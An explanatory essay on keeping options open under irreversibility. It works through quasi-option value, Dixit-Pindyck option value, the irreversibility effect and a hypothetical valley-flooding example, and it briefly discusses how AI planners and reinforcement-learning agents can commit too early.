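# Keeping Options Open When an Optimising System Settles on One Plan

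## What does it mean for a system to converge on one plan?

An optimising system compares possible plans against some measure of success and acts on the best one. Human planners, markets, learning algorithms and AI systems all do this in different ways. The system converges as it narrows many candidate plans to one. This is usually what we want, since nobody can carry out every plan at once. It becomes a problem when the system was wrong about a fact or about which goals were worth pursuing, and the plan has already made better alternatives unavailable. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, first in cases involving dams and wilderness.

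Suppose a regional planning system has to decide whether to flood a river valley for a hydroelectric reservoir. The system could be a ministry with its engineers, or a program the ministry runs. Its objective, the quantity it tries to maximise, is the valley's net benefit to the region over the coming decades. It searches over possible dam sites, heights and opening dates, and also considers leaving the river alone.

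The system lacks some of the information it needs for a good decision. Some facts are uncertain, such as how much silt the river carries, how much power the region will want, and whether some fish lives only in this river. Values are uncertain too, because nobody knows how people fifty years from now will weigh a wild valley against cheap electricity. The resource economists Fisher and Hanemann (1986) treat both kinds of uncertainty alike in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*. Information about either may arrive later, and only some first choices leave anyone able to use it.

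An option here is a course of action that someone can still take later. Before the valley is flooded, the region can choose either to flood it or to keep it. After twenty years under water, restoring the valley to what it was would be impossible or very expensive. Irreversibility is the degree to which undoing an action is expensive, slow or impossible.

### Three ways to plan the valley

Fisher and Hanemann modelled an authority deciding whether to control pollution in a lake, and their model also applies to the planner. The planner acts on three dates: today, the day the results of a river survey arrive, and a day ten years from now, when the figures for power demand are available. The actions on those dates are x₁, x₂ and x₃, the net benefits are N₁, N₂ and N₃, and β is the discount on later benefits. E₁, E₂ and E₃ are averages over what might be true, given what the planner knows at each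 date.

An open-loop plan fixes all three actions today:

choose x₁, x₂, x₃ to maximise E₁[N₁ + βN₂ + β²N₃]

For the valley, that might mean flooding it this year, adding turbines when the survey is due, and raising the dam wall in ten years. The survey's findings would not change the plan. According to course notes from Texas A&M (2023), simulation models often work like this, with every decision "set in stone" beforehand, although real decision makers respond to the situation they are in.

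An open-loop policy with feedback solves the same problem but commits only to x₁. When the survey comes in, the planner updates the estimates and solves again for the remaining dates, but each calculation treats the current estimates as final. Fisher and Hanemann conclude that the open-loop plan and the open-loop policy with feedback therefore pick the same action at the first date. If flooding comes out slightly ahead on today's estimates, then under both, the planner floods the valley today. If the survey later shows that the fish lived nowhere else, the planner with feedback has very little left to decide, because the valley is already flooded.

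A closed-loop policy puts the later decisions inside the first calculation:

choose x₁ to maximise E₁[N₁ + β max over x₂ of E₂[N₂ + β max over x₃ of E₃[N₃]]]

This formula differs from the open-loop one only in the position of the "max". With the "max" inside the average, the second action can depend on the survey result, whereas the open-loop formula uses the same action for every result. Responding to each result separately can never do worse, on average, than one fixed response, so allowing for future information never lowers the computed value of a first move. But it raises the value of some moves more than others. The survey can change what happens next if the river is still running when the results arrive, but it can change hardly anything if the valley is already flooded. Economists call the value of being able to learn before choosing "quasi-option value".

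A closed-loop policy may still flood the valley today, like the others, if every year without the dam means blackouts. Fisher and Hanemann also assume that information arrives whatever the planner does, though they concede in a footnote that some knowledge comes only from acting. If the main unknown is how the reservoir would behave, the chance to find out is a reason to build.

In many control problems, the gap between the feedback policy and the closed-loop policy is tiny. *On the Feedback Law in Stochastic Optimal Nonlinear Control* (2020) shows that repeatedly solving an open-loop problem from the current state, over ever shorter horizons, comes within order ε⁴ of the true optimum, where ε is a perturbation parameter. This difference is negligible when ε is small. A vehicle that drifts slightly off course can steer back, so its controller loses little by not planning for what it will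 learn later. Flooding a valley is different, because no small correction next year will restore the river.

A system can therefore settle completely on one policy without settling on one sequence of actions. For example, a single policy could be to survey the river, leave the valley alone if the fish lives only there, and otherwise flood it once demand passes a set level. A system that has converged on this policy has still left the valley's future open. Conversely, a planner who revises the plan every January may have ruled out nearly every alternative on the first day.

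### Lost in the search, or lost in the world

A second distinction is between rejecting an option and making it impossible to carry out. Suppose that on Monday the planning system drops a design for a small weir upstream because the large dam scored higher. On Tuesday the region could still build the weir, and if someone corrects the silt figure and runs the search again, the weir may score highest. A year later the dam's gates close and flood the valley where the weir would have stood. A new search can still give the weir the best score, but the region can no longer build it there.

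The AI researcher Abram Demski draws nearly the same distinction in *Selection vs Control*. A selection process can try any candidate, see how good it is and go back to an earlier one. Trying one candidate does not make the others worse, and only the final output matters. Demski's example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly changes a candidate solution and tests the results. A controller, such as the guidance system of a heat-seeking missile, can take only one path through the world, and each step changes which steps remain possible. A later post, *Control vs Selection*, gives the everyday example of someone who compares several blueprints for a house and then builds only one.

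Most capable systems do both selection and control. A chess program examines many moves internally and then plays one that it cannot take back, and Demski thinks that putting a search inside a controller is the best known way to build a powerful controller. The valley planner works the same way, comparing plans in a model before acting on the river. The search can do no better than its model, so a wrong silt figure will make it reject the weir every time until somebody corrects the figure. If the next step is another round of study, the error only wastes some computing time, but if the next step is to close the gates, it can cause real losses in the region.

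A system can close off alternatives without searching through them. Demski was responding to a paper that reserved the word "optimizer" for systems that search internally for whatever scores high on an explicit objective. That definition excludes thermostats and also plants, which achieve complicated things apparently without a list of candidates. Lost options are a concern for this wider class of systems too. For example, a water authority that follows a rule of thumb and builds a dam wherever demand exceeds supply can flood the valley without considering the weir.

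### If no act can be undone, what does "irreversible" mean?

An obvious objection to singling out irreversible steps is that every act is irreversible, because nobody can change the past. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the example of Jones, who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working and can never get the afternoon back. Fisher (2000), in *Reflections on Irreversibility*, recalls that he and John Krutilla heard this objection in the 1970s, when they first argued that irreversibility should count in economic decisions. They also heard the opposite, that nothing is irreversible, because with enough technique and money people can restore whatever they have damaged or find a substitute.

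Both replies treat a difference of degree as a yes-or-no question. The region can never change the fact that it flooded the valley, but the planner needs to know how much of the effect would remain if people later wanted it gone. Sunstein suggests treating reversibility as a continuum and asking what it would cost to reverse an effect. MichaelA (2023), in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, adds that an effect can go away either because it fades once people stop sustaining it or because people work to undo it.

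Flooded valleys lie somewhere in the middle of the range. In 2024 crews finished removing four hydroelectric dams from the Klamath River, on the border of Oregon and California. The removal reconnected over 640 km of habitat for migrating fish, according to *Rewilding the upper Klamath River Basin* (2026). CalTrout (2026), the conservation group whose regional director led that study, reported that Chinook salmon were back in 88% of their historical range within two migratory seasons. The work needed a year of preparatory construction, and utilities contributed $200 million, according to the American Society of Civil Engineers' *Water flows freely where a dam once stood* (2025). Nearly two years after the removal, the US Geological Survey still described the restoration of 2,200 acres of formerly submerged land as unfinished (*Klamath dams are down*). These dams were fairly easy to give up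 because they produced only marginal amounts of power and served neither irrigation nor flood control. Removing a dam that supplies a city's drinking water would be harder.

A workable measure of irreversibility is the time and resources needed to return to an equally good position. This is a better target than an identical position. In *Persistence and reversibility of wild animal welfare interventions*, Eckerström Liedholm compares undoing an action to cleaning spilt flour off a floor. Most of it comes up easily, but the last particle is practically impossible to find, so complete reversal is a poor test. Aiming for an equally good position also excludes trivial cases. In Sunstein's example, a lost wisdom tooth never grows back, but its former owner is usually no worse off.

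This measure depends heavily on whether substitutes exist. Fisher compares damming the Grand Canyon with burning the coal or oil that would generate the same electricity. Both are physically permanent, but other deposits and energy sources can replace the fuel, while for many people nothing can replace the canyon. Even a very skilful reconstruction would not satisfy people who value an authentic landscape, much as a copy does not satisfy someone who wanted the original painting.

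How irreversible a decision is therefore depends partly on values. Fisher and Hanemann accept this. They count a decision as irreversible when, as far as anyone can foresee, reversing it would never be worthwhile. By that definition, a decision that wiped out a lake's trout might not count as irreversible if the trout mattered little compared with the authority's other aims. This is awkward for a planner who is unsure which values are right, because that planner is also unsure how irreversible the flooding would be. A reservoir with good fishing would adequately replace the valley under one set of values, while under another, nothing equally good could be brought back at any price or over any length of time.

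### Why the way back can cost more than the way in

Polluted lakes show that reversing a change can be harder than making it. When phosphorus from sewage and farmland builds up in a shallow lake, algae multiply, the water clouds and the underwater plants die. Reducing the phosphorus to its old level may not bring the plants back. The lake recovers along a different path from the one by which it declined, which ecologists call hysteresis.

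Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands is a well-documented case. Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues (2007) found in *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes* that the plant-dominated state disappeared in the late 1960s, with phosphorus above 0.20 milligrams per litre, and returned only below 0.10. In 1979 the authorities cut the inflow of phosphorus to about a third. The algae declined promptly, but the water stayed murky because wind and bottom-feeding bream kept stirring up the sediment. Clear water returned to the whole lake only from 1996, after commercial fishing had reduced the number of bream. The recovery took about seventeen years and required removing fish that helped keep the lake murky, as well as reversing the original cause.

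Researchers dispute how typical Lake Veluwe is. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, examined 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States and found no sign of two separate stable states. In the lakes with enough data for five-year averages, nutrient levels explained over 80% of the variation in chlorophyll, a pigment used to measure algae. This is strong evidence against assuming that every murky lake is stuck. But it conflicts with the Dutch record less than it first appears to, because the algae in Lake Veluwe also responded quickly, while the water clarity and the plants lagged. Delays are common even in lakes that aren't stuck. *The dilemma of controlling cultural eutrophication of lakes* describes a review of 35 cases, which found that most lakes took 10 to 15 years to settle after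 phosphorus inputs fell.

Timing also affects how hard a plan is to reverse. In Fisher and Hanemann's sketch of a trout population, the fish recover, slowly and perhaps incompletely, if nutrients stop building up in the lake early enough. If the build-up stops later, another species has taken the trout's place, and the trout may never return, even in clean water. Similarly, silt settles behind a dam on a muddy river every year, so removing the dam after five years would uncover something close to the old valley floor, while removing it after fifty would uncover a plain of sediment.

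## How much is an open option worth?

A plain cost-benefit test approves a project if its net present value is above zero. Net present value is the project's expected benefits minus its expected costs, with later amounts discounted. Economists showed that this test approves too many irreversible projects. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied projects with uncertain environmental costs, such as the development of wild land. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests.

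The error arises because analysts who don't know what a forest will be worth in twenty years commonly use the average of the possible values as if it were certain. Like the open-loop plan for the valley, this shortcut leaves out the choices people could make once they know the true value.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, use Jensen's inequality to prove that the shortcut of working with averages can understate the value of keeping the forest but never overstate it. Here, the inequality implies that the average of the larger of two uncertain numbers is never less than the larger of their averages. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, conceded that the shortcut may seem irrational, but added that generations of analysts, himself included, had used it.

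Arrow and Fisher's correction is called the quasi-option value. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) describes it as a shadow tax on development, an amount to subtract from the value of developing so that an analyst who ignores future information still makes the right choice. Arrow and Fisher wrote that an irreversible action may still be worth taking. When the economist Myrick Freeman argued that the correction is not always positive, Fisher and Hanemann replied that he had confused it with the whole net benefit of preservation, which can be negative.

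Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, connected the correction with the more familiar value of information, which is how much better a decision-maker expects to do with a piece of information than without it. The quasi-option value is a conditional value of information, meaning what the news will be worth if the forest is still there when it arrives.

### Traeger's two-period model

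Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, separates the value of learning from the value of merely being able to act later. His model has two dates. At the first, the region either floods the valley (x₁ = 1) or leaves it alone (x₁ = 0). At the second it chooses again (x₂), but a flooded valley stays flooded, so x₁ = 1 forces x₂ = 1. A relevant fact, θ, is unknown at the first date but known by the second. Benefits are u₁(x₁) at the first date and u₂(x₁, x₂, θ), already discounted to today, at the second. E is the average over the possible values of θ.

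Flooding now is worth

A = u₁(1) + E[u₂(1, 1, θ)]

Leaving the valley alone at the first date has three different values, depending on what the planner takes into account:

- Postponing with learning: L = u₁(0) + E[max over x₂ of u₂(0, x₂, θ)]
- Postponing without learning: P = u₁(0) + max over x₂ of E[u₂(0, x₂, θ)]
- Now or never: N = u₁(0) + E[u₂(0, 0, θ)]

In L the planner picks the best x₂ for each θ. In P the planner can still flood later but has to pick x₂ on today's knowledge. In N a valley that escapes flooding today escapes it for good. L is never smaller than P, and P is never smaller than N. The measures are the gaps between these values:

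net present value = A − N

simple option value = P − N

quasi-option value = L − P

The region should flood now if A is larger than L. Subtracting N from both sides gives Traeger's rule that the region should act now only if net present value exceeds quasi-option value plus simple option value.

His numerical example fits the valley well. Flooding costs 1 immediately. It then brings benefits worth 4 if the fish also lives in other rivers, and 0 if it lives only here, because its loss would cancel out the value of the power. The two cases are equally likely, and leaving the valley alone counts as 0 throughout. The net present value of flooding is therefore −1 + ½ × 4 = 1, so building passes the plain test.

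If the region waits, it moves both the cost and the benefits to the second date. The discount factor b, a number below 1, is today's value of one unit at that date. Without the survey, a postponed dam is worth b × (−1 + 2) = b, which is the simple option value. With the survey, the region builds only in the good case and earns 3 there, so waiting is worth ½ × 3b = 1.5b. The quasi-option value is the difference, b/2. Waiting is better than building now when 1.5b exceeds 1, that is, when b exceeds 2/3.

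| | b = 0.9 | b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Net present value of flooding now | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Simple option value (b) | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Quasi-option value (b/2) | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Sum of the two option values | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Better choice | wait | flood now |
| Advantage over the other choice | 0.35 | 0.10 |

At a discount rate of 5% a year, b falls to 2/3 after a little over eight years. The region should therefore wait for a survey that takes five years but not for one that takes ten. With the ten-year survey, both option values are still positive, but together they are worth less than having the dam now.

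The same rule can compare the loss from delay with the value of learning. Delay by itself loses 1 − b, since the region gets the same project later, and learning adds b/2. Waiting is therefore better at b = 0.9, where the loss is 0.10 and the gain is 0.45, but not at b = 0.6, where they are 0.40 and 0.30. For business investment, Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, wrote that a firm should invest only when deferring costs more than the expected value of the information. *When to Commit and When to Defer* (2026) makes a similar split for decisions with many stages. It measures both the gain from waiting and adapting and the advantage of acting at once against the same benchmark of carrying out a fixed action later.

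Without the survey, a planner who waits will build the dam at the second date and lose 1 half the time. The survey prevents this loss, so its value is half of 1, discounted, which gives the quasi-option value of b/2. This value stays the same if the good payoff falls from 4 to 2, although the net present value drops to 0. If the good payoff is only 1.5, an uninformed planner never builds. The survey is then useful because it reveals the cases where building would earn 0.5, and the quasi-option value is b/4.

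Hanemann's word "conditional" also affects the numbers. Suppose the survey results arrive only if somebody pays for them. At b = 0.9 the quasi-option value is 0.45, but the region should pay at most 0.35, because without the survey it would flood now and get 1 rather than wait uninformed and get 0.90. At b = 0.6 it should pay nothing, since it will flood before the results come in. Fisher and Hanemann's 1989 paper gives the general result that quasi-option value is at least as large as the ordinary value of information, so a planner who used it as a research budget could overspend.

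### How large is it in practice?

Fisher and Hanemann tried their formula on a partly hypothetical case, a wild relative of corn found in the Sierra de Manantlán in Mexico. Breeders might use it to create a perennial corn, unless development destroys the tract where it grows. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25% chance that preserving the tract would bring any benefit, and a 90% chance that developing it would. The expected future benefits were $0.763 billion for preservation and $3.111 billion for development. The quasi-option value came to $0.328 billion.

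Development looks far better on these averages, but that is no reason to hurry, because the owners could develop the tract later and still collect most of the benefit. They should develop it now only if the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than $0.328 billion. An analyst who ignored what the owners could learn by waiting would recommend developing now for any immediate advantage.

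There is little field evidence. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes work on Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but had a considerably smaller effect than more ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. The chapter also describes a survey about water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa. The answers implied that a year's chance to learn was worth over 75% of what people would pay for cleaner water. That survey had 158 respondents and asked about hypothetical payments, so it only weakly supports a high figure. The two results are too far apart to give a rule of thumb, so a planner has to do the calculation for each case.

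### The Dixit-Pindyck option value

Firms face the same problem when they build factories, and financial economists developed a measure of their own. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck brought it to a wide audience in their textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). They compare an opportunity to invest with a call option, which is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. A firm that invests uses up the option. The Dixit-Pindyck option value is what the freedom to postpone adds to a now-or-never choice:

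Dixit-Pindyck option value = max(A, L) − max(A, N)

For the valley at b = 0.9, this is 1.35 − 1 = 0.35. At b = 0.6 it is 1 − 1 = 0, because the region would not use its freedom to wait. The decision rule is to wait if the value is positive and to follow the plain net present value test if it is zero.

Quasi-option value is the value of what the region can learn, assuming it waits. The Dixit-Pindyck value is the region's total gain from being free to wait, compared with having to decide today. It can be positive even when there is nothing to learn, for example if a dam will be much cheaper to build in ten years.

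Fisher argued in 1997 that the two measures were formally equivalent, which would have let environmental economists borrow results from the much larger literature on financial options. In the notation above, he subtracts max(A, P) from max(A, L) and treats the result as L − P, the quasi-option value. That works only if waiting is the better choice whether or not the planner expects to learn. In the valley at b = 0.9, a planner who expects to learn will wait, but one who doesn't will flood now. The subtraction then gives 1.35 − 1 = 0.35, whereas L − P is 0.45. So the proof fails when the prospect of learning changes the decision, which is the only time a planner needs an option value.

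In *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, Mensink and Requate pointed out flaws in Fisher's proof that the two values are equal. Fisher conceded in 2005 that they are equal only in special cases. Mensink and Requate split the Dixit-Pindyck value into the quasi-option value and a part due to postponement alone. For the valley at b = 0.9, these parts are 0.45 and −0.10.

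Dixit and Pindyck's example shows a similar gap. A factory costs 1,600 and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for 200 now, and from next year it will sell permanently for either 300 or 100, with equal probability. The interest rate is 10%. Building now has a net present value of 600, a fixed plan to build next year is worth 545, and waiting to see the price before deciding is worth 773. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) puts the Dixit-Pindyck value at 173 and the quasi-option value at 227.

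That paper recommends dropping quasi-option value as a decision tool, partly because the measure ignores this year's income. If the factory could earn 50 more this year, waiting would cost 50 more and the Dixit-Pindyck value would fall by 50, but the quasi-option value would stay at 227. The criticism is fair against anyone who compares quasi-option value alone with net present value. In the valley at b = 0.9, that means comparing 0.45 with 1, which wrongly favours flooding. Traeger agrees that the Dixit-Pindyck value is probably the more straightforward decision rule, but prefers the other pair of measures for understanding the trade-off because they show the gain from learning and the cost of delay separately. The separate figures are more useful to a planner deciding whether to pay for more research.

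The names can still be confusing, because the OECD chapter defines quasi-option value as the expected value of waiting minus the value of developing now or preserving for ever, whichever is higher. When waiting is best, this equals the Dixit-Pindyck value.

### How far above its cost should a project be?

With only two dates, the planner chooses between now and later. Many real projects stay available for years while their value rises and falls, so the planner needs a rule for when to stop waiting. McDonald and Siegel (1982) derived one in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*. Their opening example is a canal through Everglades National Park. The canal would damage the ecology irreversibly, so its benefits should exceed its costs by some margin before construction begins.

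Let V be the present value of the finished project's benefits and I the cost of building it. V changes at random from year to year in proportion to its size, with volatility σ. The interest rate is r. The payout rate δ is the yearly benefit from a finished project as a share of V, which the owner goes without while waiting. The owner should invest when V first reaches

V* = I × k / (k − 1)

where k is the positive solution of ½σ²k(k − 1) + (r − δ)k = r.

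If the interest and payout rates are both 4% and volatility is 20%, the middle term disappears because r equals δ, which leaves 0.02 × k(k − 1) = 0.04. Then k(k − 1) = 2, which gives k = 2 and V* = 2I, so the owner should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs.

In the same model, an unused opportunity below the threshold is worth (V* − I) × (V/V*)ᵏ. When V is 1.5 times the cost, building now earns 0.5 for each unit of cost, while the unused opportunity is worth 1 × 0.75² = 0.5625. Waiting is slightly better, although the plain test shows a profit of 50%. Even a project that only breaks even today is worth 0.25 as an opportunity, because the owner can profit if V rises and walk away if it falls.

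The threshold is sensitive to the inputs. With the other figures unchanged, the project has to be worth about 1.4 times its cost if volatility is 10%, and about 3.7 times if it is 40%. At 20% volatility, a 4% chance each year that the opportunity suddenly becomes worthless, say because a rival gets there first, lowers the threshold from 2 to about 1.6. The factor of two is therefore an illustration that doesn't apply to every irreversible choice. The formula also assumes that the opportunity has no fixed expiry date and that the owner can always decline it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models companies deciding when to adopt AI, repeats an older warning that not every sequential decision is a real option. To have one, the decision-maker needs a credible right to act later, a limit on possible losses and a meaningful choice at the end.

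### Does maximising expected value undervalue open options?

In *Metis AI*, Li (2026) applies Arrow and Fisher's work to AI. Li argues that most AI design relies on expected-value optimisation, which "will systematically underweight" quasi-option value because it treats a decision as a one-shot calculation. Li concludes that such an optimiser commits too early and too aggressively.

This is correct for a system that really does calculate that way. In the valley at b = 0.9, a one-shot evaluation compares 1 for flooding with 0 for never flooding, and floods. An open-loop plan, which fixes the later action in advance, compares 1 with 0.90 and floods too. Both give up the extra 0.35 from waiting. In Traeger's model the error can only go in this direction, because ignoring later choices lowers the computed value of waiting and leaves the value of flooding as it was. (The model has only all-or-nothing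 choices. Larry Epstein's theorem shows that the prospect of learning can favour a larger commitment when partial ones are possible.)

Li blames the objective of maximising expected value for an error that comes from one procedure for pursuing it. A closed-loop policy also maximises expected value and avoids the error. It allows for a different response to each survey result, so it compares 1 with 1.35 and waits. Quasi-option value is the difference between two expected values, L and P, so an expected-value maximiser that computes L has already counted it. Dixit and Pindyck's high thresholds come from the same kind of calculation, because V* is the point at which investing maximises expected discounted value.

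A closed-loop planner should leave quasi-option value out. Fisher and Hanemann agreed with Freeman in 1985 that it is a product of a well-structured analysis, not an input to one. Freeman and his co-authors later wrote, in a passage the OECD chapter quotes, that someone who knows how to follow the optimal sequential strategy has no reason to calculate it. Adding it would count learning twice. At b = 0.6, the closed-loop figures are 1 for flooding and 0.90 for waiting. A planner who added a bonus of 0.30 for keeping options open would get 1.20 for waiting and wrongly choose to wait, losing 0.10.

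Closed-loop calculations are common in AI and decision theory. The agent in *Unintended Consequences* (2026) values an action by its immediate payoff plus the discounted value of choosing well tomorrow with whatever it has learned. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour through trial and reward, also aims for a policy that responds to each situation as it arises. Its objective counts later rewards too, so Li's "one-shot" description doesn't fit.

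Such a system can still commit too early if its discount factor is too low. According to *Why wait?* (2026), reinforcement learning researchers mostly choose the discount factor for computational convenience, which makes their agents impatient. Suppose an agent in the valley problem discounts by 1% per step. It will wait for a survey 40 steps away but flood the valley if the survey is 41 steps away, because 0.99⁴⁰ is just above 2/3 and 0.99⁴¹ is just below. If the people the agent works for hardly discount the future, flooding the valley is a serious mistake, even though it is optimal under the agent's discount factor. The agent's designers could correct this by raising its discount factor.

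A wrong model of the world does similar damage and is harder to notice. Keep b at 0.9 and suppose the true chance of the bad case is 50%, but the planner puts it at 10%. The planner computes 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6 for flooding now and 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.43 for waiting, so it floods. The method is closed-loop and the arithmetic is right, but on the true odds flooding is worth only 1 and waiting is worth 1.35. The planner places little value on the survey because it is already fairly confident of the result. It would wait only if it put the chance of the bad case above about 23%. The same thing can happen when the planner wrongly treats a goal as settled.

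## When is it better to commit than to wait?

The valley planner could only flood everything or nothing, and the survey would arrive whatever the planner did. Under those conditions, the prospect of better information can only strengthen the case for waiting. The irreversibility effect is economists' name for the general tendency of such a prospect to favour the more reversible choice now. Under other conditions, the effect can be weakened or reversed.

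Epstein's *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980), the standard analysis, compares decision-makers who face the same uncertainty today and differ only in how much they will know when they make their second decision. One signal counts as more informative than another if everybody would do at least as well with it, whatever they had to decide.

When the choice to flood a valley is all-or-nothing, the value of flooding now doesn't depend on how good a later survey is, because the flooding can't be undone. Waiting is worth at least as much with a better survey as with a worse one. So if waiting is the right choice with the worse survey, it is also right with the better one.

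With a discount factor of 0.9, flooding the valley now is worth 1. Waiting is worth 0.90 without a survey, 1.17 with a survey that is right nine times in ten, and 1.35 with a perfect survey. The planner should wait if the survey is right more than about 81% of the time.

### Committing part of the way

Most projects come in more than one size. In one of Epstein's examples, a planner decides how much of a unit of farmland to pave for highways. The planner can pave more later but can't turn a highway back into a farm.

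Let x₁ be the amount of farmland left intact today, and let ξ stand for the planner's beliefs at the time of the second decision. J(x₁, ξ) is the best later payoff the planner can then expect. Epstein's theorem is about the slope of J, meaning how much the later payoff rises if x₁ is slightly larger. In well-behaved problems:

- If the slope is convex in the beliefs, better information raises the best x₁.
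- If the slope is concave in the beliefs, better information lowers the best x₁.
- If it is neither, some improvements in information raise the best x₁ and others lower it.

"Convex" here means that the average of the slope over several beliefs is at least as large as the slope at the average belief. Better information spreads out the beliefs the planner might end up with, without changing their average. If the slope is convex, this spread raises the average slope, so a larger x₁ becomes more attractive.

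The slope is convex in the farmland case. Suppose the last hectare is equally likely to turn out to be worth 2 more as a farm than as a road, or 2 less. A planner who will learn nothing expects a difference of 0, so keeping the hectare adds nothing. A planner who will find out can keep the farm in the first case and pave it in the second, so having kept it is worth 1 more on average. A planner who expects more information therefore paves less now. Only some information has this effect, though. If two possible findings would both lead the planner to keep all the remaining farmland, being able to tell them apart doesn't change today's choice.

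In Epstein's harder case, a saver divides wealth between three periods. Savings earn a known return in the first period and an uncertain one in the second, and the saver may learn something about the second return before deciding how much to invest at it. Spending is irreversible because spent money can't be invested. One might expect the saver to spend less now, to keep more money available for acting on the information.

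But better information also makes the saver better off in later periods, which is a reason to spend more today. Which effect is larger depends on relative risk aversion, a measure of how fast extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. The prospect of information raises saving when relative risk aversion is below 1, lowers it when it is above 1, and makes no difference when it is exactly 1.

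Suppose savings earn nothing in the first period and then either quadruple or shrink to a quarter, with equal probability, and the saver doesn't discount the future. If the saver expects to learn the return before choosing how much to spend in the second period, the share of wealth saved in the first period changes slightly. It rises from 71.9% to 73.8% with risk aversion of ½, and falls from 71.1% to 70.3% with risk aversion of 2.

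Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found a similar dividing line for products that may prove toxic, where the harm depends on accumulated use. In their model, the prospect of better information reliably leads people to use less today only if "prudence", the strength of the motive to save against future risks, is more than twice their aversion to risk. For a common family of preferences, this again means relative risk aversion below 1. They note that estimates of relative risk aversion run from 0.1 to 100, so the condition is hard to check. When the condition does hold, irreversibility makes people more cautious still. In their numerical example with risk aversion of ½, the prospect of better information cuts today's use from 10 to 4, or to below 2 if people can't remove the substance faster than it decays.

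Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the effect holds more widely than this suggests. They reconsider another of Epstein's examples, a firm that must order machines before it learns the price of its product but can hire workers afterwards. The prospect of better information sometimes leads the firm to order more machines, which looks like a larger commitment. Narain and her co-authors measure the firm's flexibility by the range of output it can produce later. Where workers can't easily replace machines, a bigger plant gives a wider range, so ordering more machines is the more flexible choice.

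This is a sensible way to measure flexibility, but it makes the effect less useful as a rule of thumb, because the planner has to work out which choice is the flexible one before applying the rule.

Narain and colleagues also object that Gollier's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Epstein's theorem helps to settle this objection. When the slope is neither convex nor concave, no result covers every possible improvement in information, but the irreversibility effect can still appear with a particular survey. Narain and colleagues accept that the saver is a true exception. In their simulations, it results from an unwillingness to shift consumption between periods rather than from a dislike of risk. They think such cases are probably unimportant in practice.

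In *Option Value and Flexibility*, Salanié and Treich (2009) prove that the effect of future information on today's choice is generically ambiguous, and they identify every kind of model in which it is not. These include all the classical models in this literature. The clear results therefore depend a good deal on which models economists chose to study, and someone deciding how much to commit has to examine the particular case.

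### When only a trial reveals the facts

So far the information has arrived by itself. Freeman challenged Arrow and Fisher on this point in 1984, in the article where he confused quasi-option value, which is never negative, with the net benefit of preservation. (In the valley at a discount factor of 0.6, the first is 0.30 and the second is 0.90 − 1 = −0.10.)

Freeman was right that people learn nothing by waiting if they can learn a project's consequences only by starting it. Two other economists, Miller and Lad, made the same point independently. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning, and agree that it strengthens the case for at least some development.

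Suppose the valley's payoffs and the discount factor of 0.9 stay the same, but the unknown fact is whether the fish can survive in a reservoir. If no study could answer that without a reservoir, waiting is worth only 0.90 and the region should flood the valley now. But if a small trial reservoir on a side stream would answer it by the second date, the region could build the trial, leave the main valley alone until then and get 1.35 minus the cost of the trial. This is better than flooding the valley now if the trial costs less than 0.35.

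Fisher and Hanemann's example of dependent learning is oil off the California coast, where a company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough to sell. They think most conservation decisions are different. The main unknown in those is usually what the wild land is worth, and scientists can study that without developing the land, for example by testing whether its plants have medical uses. Such research still costs money, and someone has to organise it.

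The amount of development needed to gain information also matters. Freeman assumed that any development, however small, would reveal everything. Fisher and Hanemann reply that the right policy depends on how fast information grows with the project's size. If a tiny trial reveals nearly everything, the planner should run one and leave the rest undeveloped. If larger trials keep revealing more, something between a tiny trial and full development may be best.

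### When waiting is irreversible too

In climate policy, both acting and waiting have effects that are hard to undo. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for a long time, so a country that delays cutting its emissions can't easily take back what it has emitted. But a country that builds expensive equipment to cut emissions can't get its money back if the damage from warming turns out to be small. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, therefore describes the prospect of learning as a reason both to emit less now and to invest less in pollution control.

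To compare these reasons, suppose a country can spend 10 on equipment that stops its emissions, either now or in ten years. Warming is equally likely to be harmless or harmful, and scientists will know which in ten years. If it is harmful, this decade's emissions would cause damage of 6 and all later emissions would cause 24. The example ignores discounting.

Building now costs 10. If the country could not learn whether warming is harmful, this would be the best choice, since building later would cost 13 on average and never building would cost 15. If it can learn, it can wait and build only if warming proves harmful. It then expects damage of 3 from this decade's emissions and building costs of 5, a total of 8, so it should wait. But if this decade's emissions would cause damage of 12 instead of 6 when warming is harmful, waiting would cost 6 + 5 = 11 and the country should build now. In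 this example, waiting is worthwhile only if the expected lasting damage from ten more years of emissions is less than 5, the amount the country expects to save by not building unneeded equipment.

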